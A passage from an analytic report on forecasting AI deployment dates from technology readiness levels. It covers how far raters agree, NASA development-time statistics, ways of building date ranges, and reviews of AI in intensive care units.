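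| JRC's version for AI | Single step | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | Single step | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | RAIL panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

Changing only the scale changed the average rating by one and a half levels. Using the JRC's version, the model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, including one whose real-world test was reconstructing a single object with a stereo camera. The model's output mentioned that one object was little evidence, but the rating stayed at 7.

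The panel gave the same rating as the single-step method on eight theses and a lower one on two. In a thesis about detecting tomatoes, the copy responsible for data quality found a sentence stating that the real images used for validation were unevenly divided between classes, which capped the thesis at level 4. The single-step method had missed that sentence and rated the thesis at level 5.

The panel also questionably judged that one image-analysis model had been demonstrated at level 7 because it was running on a public cloud service, although being available online is not the same as a trial with real users. A cap lowered that rating to 4 as well, so the error did not affect the result.

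None of this shows that the panel is accurate, because no expert had rated the theses. Vasquez and colleagues argue that student projects are rarely one step from deployment, which makes the JRC-based ratings look too high. But the panel's ratings could be too low. Forecasters should name the scale with every rating and never compare ratings from different scales as if the scales were the same.

### How well people agree

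Expert ratings are the usual standard for judging such software, but experts often disagree. In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, Townes rewrote NASA's definitions to make them clearer, added a level 0, and invited 22 people with experience of assessing technologies to try the new scale. Five replied, and each rated up to ten technologies from summaries of one or two pages.

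Townes measured the raters' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. In the first round it was about 0. One technology received ratings from 2 to 9, and the highest and lowest ratings were within two levels of each other for only one of the ten technologies. Four of the raters repeated the exercise at least two weeks later, and agreement between raters rose to 0.21. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings was higher, at 0.56, but in 13 of 40 cases a rater's second rating differed from the first by two levels or more.

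This was a small pilot study of technologies in general, and its raters had little training. Still, many forecasters, like these raters, have to work from short public descriptions.

Salvador-Carulla, Woods and colleagues (2024) got a much better result in *Adaptation of the technology readiness levels for impact assessment in implementation sciences*. Ten raters used a checklist to rate six projects about putting health research into practice, and the intraclass correlation was 0.90. The researchers had already used a first round with seven raters to improve the checklist and the project summaries.

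The two figures are not directly comparable, though. Townes measured the reliability of a single rater, while Salvador-Carulla and colleagues measured the reliability of the average of all ten. A standard formula (Spearman–Brown) converts one into the other:

single-rater reliability = 0.90 / (10 − 9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.47

Under the guidelines that Salvador-Carulla and colleagues used, reliability below 0.5 is poor. Their checklist did better than Townes's scale, but a single rater would be unreliable with either. By the same formula, the average of three raters using the checklist would have a reliability of about 0.73. Because readiness levels are ranks, a forecaster should take the median of three ratings, not the average, but this should help in much the same way.

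The raters should work separately. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had a panel of specialists review ratings the team had already made, and reported only occasional, minor differences. Seeing those ratings first may have influenced the specialists' judgments. The team hoped that other groups would repeat the ratings, so that the spread of answers could show how uncertain the ratings are.

### Recording a range

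With this much disagreement, a single number gives a false impression of precision. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues drew error bars where they were unsure, but some of their ranges combine uncertainty about a system's level with differences between systems. For example, they rated expert systems that update their own knowledge at TRL 5 to 9, partly because such systems ranged from prototypes to commercial products and partly because the researchers doubted that systems such as IBM's Watson worked without human maintenance. A forecaster should rate the most advanced system that meets the definition, and use a range only to show uncertainty about that system's level.

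An entry for the X-ray reader might read: "The reader is at TRL 5 to 7, most likely 7, on the JRC scale as of 1 December 2026. The range is wide because the supplier reports a silent trial on live X-rays in one hospital but has published no results, and the trial may have used stored images. A trial report would narrow the range by showing which images were used. The reader has no certificate and no known legal or data problems. Three people separately rated it 5, 7 and 7."

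An error of one level adds a step to the forecast or removes one. Among the 19 NASA technologies described earlier, the median time from level 5 to level 6 was one year, so mistaking level 5 for level 6 would typically make a forecast about a year too early. For the tiltrotor, the same mistake would have made it 22 years too early. A one-level error is also proportionally larger near the top of the scale. Rating a system at level 8 when it is at level 7 halves the number of steps left, and for a medical product the omitted step includes certification.

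A forecaster who is unsure of the current level can make a forecast from each plausible level and weight it by the probability that the level is correct. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the X-ray reader is at level 7 and a 30 percent chance that it is at level 5. If the chance of first deployment within two years is 50 percent from level 7 and 10 percent from level 5, the combined chance is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 percent, compared with 50 percent if the forecaster had considered only level 7.

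## Turning a readiness level into a range of dates

To turn a readiness level into a range of dates, a forecaster finds how long other technologies took to get from that level to TRL 9 and adds those times to today's date. Twelve aeronautical technologies with complete records took a median of about 5.4 years to get from TRL 6 to TRL 9, with a range of 1.3 to 19 years. At the median pace, an application rated at TRL 6 in December 2026 would first be deployed around April 2032. The fastest and slowest paces give a range of 2028 to 2045.

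This calculation treats past technologies as a guide to new ones, and El-Khoury and Kenley examined how far the evidence supports that.

### The records

The twelve technologies belong to the set of 19 NASA technologies described earlier, which Peisen and colleagues compiled in 1999 by interviewing NASA staff. They include grooved runways, a new type of wing and a system for breaking ice off aircraft. The records of the other seven stop at TRL 6.

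The interviewees couldn't always remember when a technology had changed level, so the researchers smoothed some of the figures. For one technology, a set of graphite-fibre bushings for jet engines, all eight steps are listed as 1.9 years each, probably because someone remembered the total and divided it by eight. The total time between two distant levels is therefore more reliable than the time for any single step.

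El-Khoury and Kenley also used a much larger set of 582 technologies that the US Army commissioned between 2005 and 2009. These records are useful for some statistical tests, but they contain planned dates, so they can't show how long development really took. They also have little detail, since most technologies had only one or two steps between TRL 3 and TRL 6. El-Khoury and Kenley read the dates off low-resolution charts, with errors of up to half a year.

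### Four assumptions

El-Khoury and Kenley sorted the existing forecasting models by what they assume about readiness levels. Each assumption in their list is stronger than the one before it:

1. Technologies pass through the levels in order.
2. Each step has its own typical duration.
3. The durations of a technology's steps are related, so early steps help to predict later ones.
4. The level number measures maturity and risk.

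#### Levels in order

If technologies pass through every level in order, uncertainty about the arrival date should shrink as the level rises, because fewer steps remain.

El-Khoury and Kenley checked this on the NASA data using the standard deviation, which measures how far the times typically lie from their average. The standard deviation of the time remaining until TRL 9 was more than ten years from every starting level up to TRL 5, and 5.6 years from TRL 6. It kept falling at higher levels, which they took as support for GAO's advice to wait until about TRL 7 before committing to a product.

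Most of the sharp drop comes from the tiltrotor, which spent 22 years at TRL 5. Without the tiltrotor, the standard deviation is 4.6 years from TRL 5 and 4.4 years from TRL 6. Uncertainty still falls as technologies advance, but the data are little evidence that reaching TRL 6 suddenly makes a date predictable.

Real projects also do not always move up the levels in order. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, assembled records for about 400 components of US nuclear warheads. Some components only appeared to move backwards, most often because staff had processed the paperwork on different dates. Others did fall back, because a technology failed to work as expected or an older part turned out not to meet the new requirements. Metcalf and colleagues corrected the paperwork errors but kept the real reversals as negative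 progress, so that their forecasts would include the risk of a mistaken rating.

#### Typical step times

The evidence that each step has its own typical duration is weaker than it first appears. El-Khoury and Kenley took the planned dates in the Army data, added random errors to imitate the delays seen in real defence projects, and then ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups have different averages. All eight comparisons showed a clear difference. *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (Kenley and El-Khoury, 2012) had already found such differences in the NASA data.

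But these tests compared a step with a longer span that contained it. In the NASA data, for example, going from TRL 1 to TRL 2 took less time than going from TRL 1 to TRL 3. This shows that the step from TRL 2 to TRL 3 takes some time, which justifies a separate level there, but it doesn't show that the two steps differ in length. The median time for each of the first five steps in the NASA data was one year.

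This matters little to a forecaster who uses the total time from the current level to TRL 9, but more to one who wants to predict when an application will reach each level along the way.

#### Fast starts and slow finishes

In the NASA data, technologies that had moved quickly so far tended to keep doing so only at the early levels. El-Khoury and Kenley calculated the correlations between step times, where 1 means a perfect positive relationship and 0 means none. The correlation between the steps from TRL 2 to 3 and from TRL 3 to 4 was 0.91, and most other pairs of steps below TRL 5 had correlations above 0.6. The step from TRL 6 to 7 had correlations of between −0.07 and 0.11 with the first three steps.

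The de-icing system, for example, took a year or less for each of its first five steps, then six years to get from TRL 6 to TRL 7. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that the lengths of early and late steps may be unrelated because, after TRL 6, researchers often pass a technology to the people who will build the working system.

Technologies that were slow over the first step tended to be fast over the last one, with a correlation of −0.61, which doesn't fit this account. With only twelve technologies and many pairs of steps to compare, this could easily be chance.

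El-Khoury and Kenley then tested about a dozen ways of forecasting the remaining steps. The simplest gave every technology the same forecast, such as the median. The best predicted a technology's later step times from its earlier ones, and its median forecast error was 15 percent lower than that of the best simple method. Every method had larger errors for the last steps. El-Khoury and Kenley warn that the best method may have done well only on this small sample, and they recommend using medians until someone has tested it on more data.

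A forecaster should therefore be careful with an AI application that went from an idea to a working prototype in a few months. That speed is almost no help in predicting how long the application will take to get from TRL 6 to TRL 9, judging by the NASA evidence.

#### The level number as a measure of risk

Several models use the level number in an equation. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compares the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programmes. It gives each programme a single starting level by averaging its components' levels, weighted by cost, and rounding down.

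| Starting TRL | Average overrun | Overrun from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

The curve has the equation

average overrun = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

where an overrun of 1 means that the programme took twice as long as planned. Dubos and colleagues reported an R² of 0.94, meaning that the curve accounted for 94 percent of the variation. But they fitted it to the five averages in the table, not to the 28 programmes. Averaging removes most of the differences between programmes that started at the same level, and those differences were large. At every starting level, at least one programme finished almost on time, while the worst overran by roughly two and a half times the average.

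Conrow repeated calculations from the 2008 journal version of this work, adjusting R² for the small number of data points. According to El-Khoury and Kenley, he got values of 0.52 and 0.02, the second of which means the readiness level explained almost none of the variation. He also fitted schedule changes from another study of NASA programmes and got an R² of 0.26, although published fits of this kind often report about 0.9.

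The broad pattern may still be right. *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 study by Katz and colleagues in which weapon systems at TRL 7 or above were less likely to fall behind schedule during full development than less mature ones. El-Khoury and Kenley think the readiness level is more useful for estimating whether a project will overrun than for estimating by how much.

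Overrun figures can help correct a date that a developer has announced. If a spacecraft programme at TRL 4 planned to take five years, the average overrun of 78 percent would extend that to 8.9 years. The correction doesn't apply to the NASA times from TRL 6 to TRL 9, because those are actual durations and already include any delays.

Because the level numbers are only ranks, El-Khoury and Kenley suggest treating each level as a separate category instead of a quantity. A forecaster who looks up past times from a given level is treating that level as a category.

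### A forecast from the NASA records

The table shows how long the twelve technologies with complete records took to reach TRL 9 from each of the later levels.

| Starting level | Median, years | Mean, years | Shortest and longest, years | Reached TRL 9 within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 2.0 and 42 | 4 of 12 |
| TRL 5 | 6.8 | 9.7 | 1.7 and 41 | 4 of 12 |
| TRL 6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1.3 and 19 | 6 of 12 |
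| TRL 7 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.6 and 13 | 7 of 12 |
| TRL 8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0 and 11 | 10 of 12 |

The twelve times from TRL 6 were 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 5, 5.7, 8.5, 9.5, 12, 14 and 19 years. The median was 5.35 years.

Adding the medians of the three steps (1.25, 1.35 and 1 year) gives only 3.6 years, which is too low for the overall median because it leaves out most of the long delays. Most technologies got through most steps quickly, but many were held up badly at one step, and not always the same one. The new wing, for instance, spent one year going from TRL 6 to TRL 7, twelve on the next step and one on the last.

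#### Choosing the range

The simplest range runs from the shortest to the longest time that the twelve past technologies took, which is 1.3 to 19 years. If the new technology resembles them, the chance that its time will fall within this range is 11 in 13, or about 85 percent.

Fitting a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, gives a smoother range. It suits development times because they can't be negative and a few are very long. Errors in a lognormal forecast are multiplicative, so taking more than twice the median time is as likely as taking less than half of it. El-Khoury and Kenley report that Dubos and Saleh found this distribution in the times spacecraft technologies took to move between levels.

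The curve fitted to the twelve times has a median of 5.0 years. Dividing and multiplying the median by about 3.3 gives an 80 percent range of roughly 1.5 to 17 years. For an application at TRL 6 in December 2026, that range puts first deployment between mid-2028 and mid-2043.

Metcalf and colleagues instead used a normal distribution, or bell curve. They added the mean times for the remaining steps, then added the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) to get the spread. Means can be added even when medians can't. However, a normal curve fits poorly when times are as skewed as NASA's. With a mean of 7.1 years and a standard deviation of 5.6, it gives a 10 percent chance that the technology will go from TRL 6 to TRL 9 in a negative amount of time.

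#### How certain the median is

Twelve cases are too few to fix the median precisely. El-Khoury and Kenley recommend the bootstrap, a way of estimating this uncertainty without assuming any particular curve. For the times from TRL 6, it works as follows:

1. Write the twelve times on slips of paper and put them in a hat.
2. Draw a slip, note the time and put the slip back. Do this twelve times.
3. Take the median of the twelve times drawn.
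4. Repeat the whole procedure thousands of times, which takes a computer a moment.

The middle 95 percent of these medians range from about 2 to 11 years, so another set of twelve similar technologies could easily have given a median of 3 or 9 years.

This interval is for the median of all such technologies, not for the arrival of the next one. With hundreds of past cases, the interval would be narrow, but individual technologies would still vary as much as before. A forecaster who gives this interval as the range of arrival dates for the next technology will be overconfident.

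#### Systems with several immature parts

A system isn't ready until its last essential part is ready. Metcalf and colleagues observe that a weapons programme might deliver 80 percent of its components on time and still finish late because of the slowest 5 to 20 percent.

Suppose an AI application needs three parts, all at TRL 6, and each has a 50 percent chance of reaching TRL 9 within 5.4 years. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three will be ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The chance would be higher if the parts shared a team or a supplier, because they would tend to be early or late together.

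Managers can avoid some of this delay by dropping a difficult part. Metcalf and colleagues allow for that by counting a warhead as finished when 95 percent of its components have reached TRL 8. A forecaster has to be stricter, because a product without the difficult part may no longer meet the definition of the application.

### When the wait runs long

Judging by the NASA times, a technology that has been expected for years may still not be close. Six of the twelve technologies took more than five years to get from TRL 6 to TRL 9. Five years after reaching TRL 6, those six had a median remaining time of about 5.8 years, slightly longer than the 5.4 years expected at the start for all twelve.

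This happens because, after five years without a deployment, the forecaster can compare the application only with the slower technologies, which took 5.7 to 19 years.

Six cases are too few to show that the remaining time really grows. The lognormal curve fitted to all twelve times gives a median remaining time of about 4.4 years after a five-year wait, compared with 5.0 at the start. By either calculation, five years of waiting shorten the expected remaining time by less than one year. A forecaster who predicted arrival in 2032 and has seen no deployment by then shouldn't just change the date to 2033.

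### Technologies that never arrive

All these times come from technologies that succeeded. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* describes three technologies that reached TRL 6 but were never used on a new aircraft: tiny grooves that reduce drag, coatings that stop insects sticking to the wings, and a system that actively controls airflow. The researchers who studied them blamed problems in everyday operation. For example, the grooves wore out, and airflow control was hard to certify. The readiness assessments had left out factors such as reliability and maintenance.

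To correct for failures, a forecaster can take the share of successful technologies that arrive by a given date and multiply it by the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of technologies at TRL 6 never reach TRL 9. Half of the successful ones arrive within 5.4 years, so a new candidate has a 0.6 × 50 = 30 percent chance of arriving in that time.

The correction has a larger effect on the median date. If 60 percent of candidates succeed, the overall chance of arrival reaches 50 percent only when five-sixths of the successful technologies have arrived, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. In the NASA data, that takes 12 years instead of 5.4. If more than half of all candidates failed, there would be no median date, and the forecaster could only give the chance of arrival by particular years.

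A candidate also becomes less likely to ever arrive the longer it goes without arriving. Out of 100 candidates, 60 would eventually arrive, 30 of them within five years. The remaining 70 would include 30 that will arrive later and 40 that never will. If nobody can tell these two groups apart, a candidate that hasn't arrived after five years has a 30 in 70 chance of ever arriving, or 43 percent, down from 60 percent at the start.

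### Estimating the remaining difficulty

The readiness level can't supply the failure rate, but two companion scales cover the remaining work. They are Mankins's Research and Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3), described earlier, and Bilbro's Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD2), which rates how hard it will be to raise a technology to a higher level.

An R&D3 grade can replace the illustrative 40 percent failure rate. If the grade implies an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of reaching TRL 9 within 5.4 years is about 40 percent. That falls to 25 percent if the grade implies a 50 percent chance of success, and to 10 percent if it implies 20 percent. These figures are probably still too high, because research can succeed technically and produce something that nobody wants to buy. They also depend on someone's judgment of the difficulty, so the forecaster should record who judged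 it and their reasons.

Cost modellers already keep difficulty separate from readiness. *Advanced Estimating Methodologies for Conceptual-Stage Development* (Alexander, 2023) estimates a project's development cost from the number of levels it has to climb, its R&D3 grade, its scale and its field of technology. In such a model, two projects going from TRL 4 to TRL 7 can have very different costs.

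The work needed to move up a level also depends on the starting level. In *Predicting the Efforts to Progress on the TRL Scale*, Klessova and Engell studied 38 IT-based industrial developments. They assigned a score of 1 to the effort of moving from TRL 3 to TRL 4, and the scores rose for later steps. Some projects needed more effort than their scores predicted, for instance because laboratory tests had missed important features of the real setting.

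NASA's costs show a similar pattern. In *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) found from the records of recent missions that costs increased most between TRL 6 and TRL 8. When they corrected for differences in how long projects spent at each step, the costs became 30 percent less variable. They concluded that unexpected events hide a steadier pattern of technical progress.

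Effort and cost don't translate directly into dates. A company can hire more engineers to integrate an X-ray reader with hospital systems, but they can't shorten a three-month trial. Effort scores are most useful for checking whether a developer has enough money and staff for the remaining steps. If the developer doesn't, the forecaster should expect one of the longer times in the range.

### Do aerospace times apply to software?

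Most of the NASA technologies were physical objects that had to be manufactured and often flown. Software is easier to change and copy, which is good reason to expect shorter times. Klessova and Engell expect the effort to rise less steeply for purely digital technologies than for physical ones such as sensors.

The NASA records include two software tools for air traffic control, and both advanced quickly. The Surface Movement Advisor, which helped airports manage aircraft on the ground, went from TRL 6 to TRL 9 in 1.3 years, the shortest time of the twelve. It took 3.4 years to get from TRL 1 to TRL 9. Direct-To, which helped controllers find shorter routes for aircraft, went from TRL 1 to TRL 6, where its record stops, in 1.6 years.

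Ford's voice control was slower, taking about six years to pass its last few levels, close to the NASA median. It was partly software, but Ford could launch it only with a new car. These three cases are too few and too old to give a base rate for modern AI, but they suggest that the product around the software can affect the deployment date as much as the software does.

By contrast, Ritschel and colleagues found that, among 43 Air Force research programmes, those on aerospace systems were more likely to move up a level than those on human systems, such as aviation medicine and the ways people work with machines. They suggest that hardware may be easier to advance because its tests give clearer results. That could apply to AI too, since it is often harder to show that a model is reliable than that an engine produces enough thrust. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of software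 from other differences between the two groups, and the researchers treat the result as only a possible finding.

There is weak evidence that times are similar across fields. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, compared the NASA times with those of 25 technologies for processing nuclear materials and concluded that they were very similar. The nuclear projects had used a different maturity scale, so the researchers had to convert the scores. They tried 33 methods and chose one partly because it made the nuclear times match NASA's. They also compared only the times from TRL 5 to TRL 7 and from TRL 6 to TRL 7. Even if the similarity is real, nuclear processing and aviation are both heavily regulated physical technologies, unlike phone apps.

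Much of the other research has the same limitation. Bakke and Haskins (2018) point out that many studies of readiness levels draw on a small number of US government programmes, often using the same NASA database. Several papers that agree may therefore be relying on mostly the same data.

The NASA times are a reasonable starting point for an AI system that controls a machine or needs a safety certificate. They are probably too long for software that a company can release over the internet without anyone's approval.

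A forecaster could allow for this by shortening all the times by the same proportion. Halving them would give a median of 2.7 years from TRL 6 and a range of about 8 months to 9.5 years. One half is a guess, and the forecaster should say so. But the slowest of the twelve NASA technologies took almost fifteen times as long as the fastest, so choosing the wrong proportion would probably matter less than not knowing whether the application will be fast or slow.

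## Extrapolating from repeated assessments

A single rating shows how far an application has come, and a second rating some years later also shows how fast it is progressing. This gives the forecaster the application's own pace, whereas the NASA times came from other technologies.

Two ratings are comparable only if the definition, the scale and the standard of evidence have stayed the same. Even then, a small change may be noise because, as Townes found, raters don't always agree with their own earlier ratings. An unchanged rating is hard to interpret too. Negotiation agents kept the same ratings in both editions of the JRC study, which could mean that they made no progress in two years or that they made too little for a nine-level scale to show.

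Rating hundreds of projects reduces the problem because errors in individual ratings partly cancel out. Researchers have done this twice for AI in intensive care.

### Two reviews of intensive care

Intensive care units monitor patients around the clock, which produces a lot of data for training AI models. The first review, *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021), collected 494 studies, published up to July 2020, that applied AI to data from adult intensive care patients. It gave each study a readiness level. On its version of the scale, a model at level 3 or 4 is a prototype. At level 5 it has passed external validation, a test on patients from another place or period. At level 6 it runs on live data without staff seeing the results, at level 7 it is part of their workflow, at level 8 it is in a clinical trial, and at level 9 it is in routine use.

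*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) continued the search to June 2024 and found another 1,263 studies.

| Level reached | Studies up to July 2020 | Studies from July 2020 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 4 or below | 441 (89%) | 936 (74%) |
| TRL 5 | 35 (7%) | 302 (24%) |
| TRL 6 | 8 (1.6%) | 5 (0.4%) |
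| TRL 7 | 0 | 5 (0.4%) |
| TRL 8 | 10 (2.0%) | 15 (1.2%) |
| TRL 9 | 0 | 0 |

Berkhout and colleagues also found that the share of studies at TRL 5 rose from 14 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2024, while the share above TRL 5 rose only from 1 to 3 percent. Researchers were testing their models much more often on patients from other hospitals, but they still rarely tried them on a working ward.

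The progress at TRL 5 is also less solid than it looks. Berkhout and colleagues checked the studies for flaws in design or analysis that could make a model seem better than it is. Only 17 percent of the TRL 5 studies from 2021 to 2024 had a low risk of such bias.

Level 8 is easier to reach on this scale than on the JRC's rubric, which requires a finished and certified system. One of the ten early trials involved three patients, and another dates from 1997. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use the NASA times between TRL 8 and TRL 9 for a model that has only been through a small trial.

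### Which uses got furthest

There are large differences between uses within the overall figures. The table shows some of the aims of the 2020–2024 studies, a few of which had more than one aim.

| Aim of the model | Studies | Above TRL 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing images or video | 62 | 13 | 21% |
| Improving mechanical ventilation | 53 | 3 | 6% |
| Predicting complications | 396 | 5 | 1% |
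| Predicting mortality | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Predicting length of stay | 52 | 0 | 0% |
| Recommending treatment | 49 | 0 | 0% |

Predicting which patients will die was the most common aim and one of the least successful. Across both reviews, none of the 505 mortality studies, including 102 from the earlier review, had got beyond TRL 5, so none had been tested on a ward. If even 1 percent of such studies normally reached a ward test, the chance of finding none in 505 would be less than 1 percent.

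Neither review explains the difference. One likely reason is that a doctor can compare the software's reading of a scan with the scan itself and act on it at once. But a doctor can't check a predicted risk of death on the spot, or know from it what to do. Mortality is also easy to study without a hospital's cooperation, because old records show who died. Nearly half of the models in the later review used data from MIMIC, a shared database of intensive care records.

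For the X-ray reader, the image studies are a better comparison than the whole field. But there are only 62 of them, so the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 33 percent.

### Extending the trend

The simplest way to extend the rise from 1 to 3 percent is a straight line, which adds half a percentage point a year. Another is to assume that the odds grow at a constant rate. The odds are the share of studies above TRL 5 divided by the share that are not, so they slightly more than tripled, from 1/99 in 2020 to 3/97 in 2024. The table shows the projection if they keep growing by the same factor every four years.

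| Year | Straight line | Constant growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1% | 1% |
| 2024 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 5% | 9% |
| 2032 | 7% | 22% |
| 2036 | 9% | 47% |

Both methods fit the two known shares perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Half of all studies would be above TRL 5 in about 2118 if the share grows in a straight line, or in about 2036 if the odds grow at a constant rate.

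The choice therefore depends on how much the forecaster thinks each trial helps later ones. A straight line makes sense if it helps only slightly, because every trial needs its own champion, budget and ethics approval. Growth in the odds makes sense if trials make later trials easier, for example because a hospital that has connected one model to its live data can reuse the connection. Growth in the odds also can never produce a share above 100 percent, whereas a straight line through the external validation figures would pass 100 percent in 2037.

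Berkhout and colleagues call the rise above TRL 5 minimal, which is true in percentage points. But the odds of a study being at TRL 5 also roughly tripled, from 14/86 to 34/66. Measured by odds, testing on wards grew about as fast as external validation, but from a much lower base.

That reading depends heavily on two small, rounded numbers. A published 1 percent could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and 3 percent could be 2.5 to 3.5. With rounding alone, constant growth in the odds could give anything from about 7 to 65 percent in 2032, and the straight line could give 4.5 to 9.5 percent.

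Chance adds more uncertainty because the counts are small. The 25 studies above TRL 5 average six or seven a year, and the 2024 figure covers less than half a year. If that figure came from five such studies, for instance, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 percent.

Even the direction of the trend depends on which years the forecaster compares. Of the 494 studies up to July 2020, 18 (3.6 percent) were above TRL 5. In the following four years, 25 of 1,263 (2.0 percent) were, so by this measure the share fell. The reviews also had slightly different rules for including studies, which could account for some of the change.

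A forecast for 2032 should therefore range from about 2 percent, if nothing changes, to more than 20 percent. Another review could narrow this range. Researchers published about 370 studies at TRL 3 to 5 in 2023. In a year with 370 studies in total, the 2028 forecasts would put about 19 studies above TRL 5 with straight-line growth and 32 with constant growth in the odds. That difference is large enough to notice.

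### Why a share of papers is not a chance of arrival

The reviews counted papers and did not follow individual models, as Berkhout and colleagues acknowledge. The finding that 2 percent of studies got beyond TRL 5 therefore does not mean that a model has a 2 percent chance of doing so. Suppose every model produced one paper as a prototype, one on external validation and one on a clinical trial. Only a third of the papers would be above TRL 5, although every model got beyond that level.

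In a fast-growing field, the share is also too low because trials come years after prototypes. The six or seven advanced studies a year are less than 2 percent of the studies published in 2023. If we assume, for illustration, that a model takes four years to get from prototype to ward, it is fairer to compare the advanced studies with the 92 studies at TRL 3 and 4 in 2019, which gives about 7 percent.

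The share of studies above TRL 5 also depends on which countries the research teams come from. Chinese teams wrote 367 studies at TRL 5 or below and one above it, while American teams wrote 295 at TRL 5 or below and nine above it. If Chinese teams published twice as many prototype studies next year, the overall share would fall even if deployment in American hospitals had not slowed.

The number of advanced studies is more encouraging than their share. The earlier review found 18 in 29 years, and the update found 25 in four years, about ten times as many per year.

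The zero at TRL 9 means that the reviewers found no published evaluation of a model in routine use. Hospitals may still be using such models, because a company that sells software to hospitals may have little reason to publish a study of it. Berkhout and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that fewer than 2 percent of the AI applications approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had detailed publications on safety and efficacy. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, a review from February 2026, hospitals in rich countries increasingly have AI tools built into their electronic health records, as dashboards and automatic alerts. Some of these tools may meet the definition of first deployment without appearing in a count of papers.

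A better method would be to follow each model over time. A forecaster could take the 35 studies that had reached TRL 5 by July 2020 and search for later papers, trial registrations and product certificates for each model. If 7 of the 35 were in routine use after five years, the five-year base rate would be 20 percent. The other 28 would count as "not yet", since some may still enter routine use. This method would also supply the failure rate that the NASA records lack.

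### Newer evidence from intensive care

The update's search ended in June 2024, so it provides little evidence about recent AI. Only 30 of its 1,263 studies used large language models. Fourteen of these had reached TRL 5, a higher share than in the field as a whole, but none had reached a higher level.

More recent reviews suggest that trials are still scarce. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, looked for randomised trials up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and the rest tested other decision-support software. In eight of the ten, the software improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. It reduced mortality in two, one testing a model that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning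 system based on machine learning.

These results can't simply extend the earlier trend, because Munoz and colleagues used a different rule, accepting only systems meant to influence decisions in real time. They found five randomised trials of AI, the same number Van de Sande and colleagues had counted by 2020, more than five years earlier. Comparing the two counts would wrongly suggest that trials had stopped, when the update alone contains 15 studies at TRL 8.

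*Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) rated 34 systematic reviews instead of individual studies. On its four-step scale of implementation, 29 reviews described only offline prototypes and none described routine, regulated use. This support is weaker than it appears because the reviews share many studies and some are several years old. *From bytes to bedside* (2024) covered 262 studies on children and newborns, most at the prototype stage, and also found no model in routine practice.

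Reaching TRL 5 can also be technically difficult. A narrative review from October 2026, also called *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, notes that models which predict sepsis and lung failure well do worse in external validation. Some of the prototypes now at TRL 4 will probably fail at that step.

### Curves fitted to papers and patents

Few fields have had their readiness rated twice, but almost all have records of papers and patents. Forecasters have long used these records to estimate maturity, on the theory that activity in a new technology starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so that the total follows an S-curve over time.

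*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, names the logistic and Gompertz curves as the two most common. The logistic curve is

total at time t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling that the total approaches, k sets the speed of growth and m is the moment when the total reaches half the ceiling. Growth is fastest at that halfway point. On a Gompertz curve it is fastest earlier, at about 37 percent of the ceiling, and the slowdown takes longer. Constant growth in the odds, as in the intensive care forecast, is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent.

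Papers and patents have no such natural ceiling, so the forecaster has to estimate one, and that estimate determines the stage assigned to the technology. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) uses common boundaries, with emergence below 10 percent of the ceiling, growth from 10 to 50 percent, maturity from 50 to 90 percent and saturation above that. A technology with 1,000 patents is emerging if the ceiling is 12,000, growing if it is 4,000 and mature if it is 1,500.

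Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. The table compares two logistic curves that both start with 10 papers and grow at the same initial rate.

| Year | Total papers, ceiling of 1,000 | Total papers, ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 75 | 79 |
| 5 | 244 | 310 |
| 10 | 912 | 5,062 |

After three years the totals differ by four papers, which a forecaster could easily attribute to chance. Much of the smaller field's growth has already happened by the time the difference is obvious.

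Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Beyond S-curves*. They took monthly counts of new papers in 148 fields from a large online archive and fitted an S-curve to the early part of each record. They used the curve to forecast the next three years and compared the result with a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent values and forecast errors.

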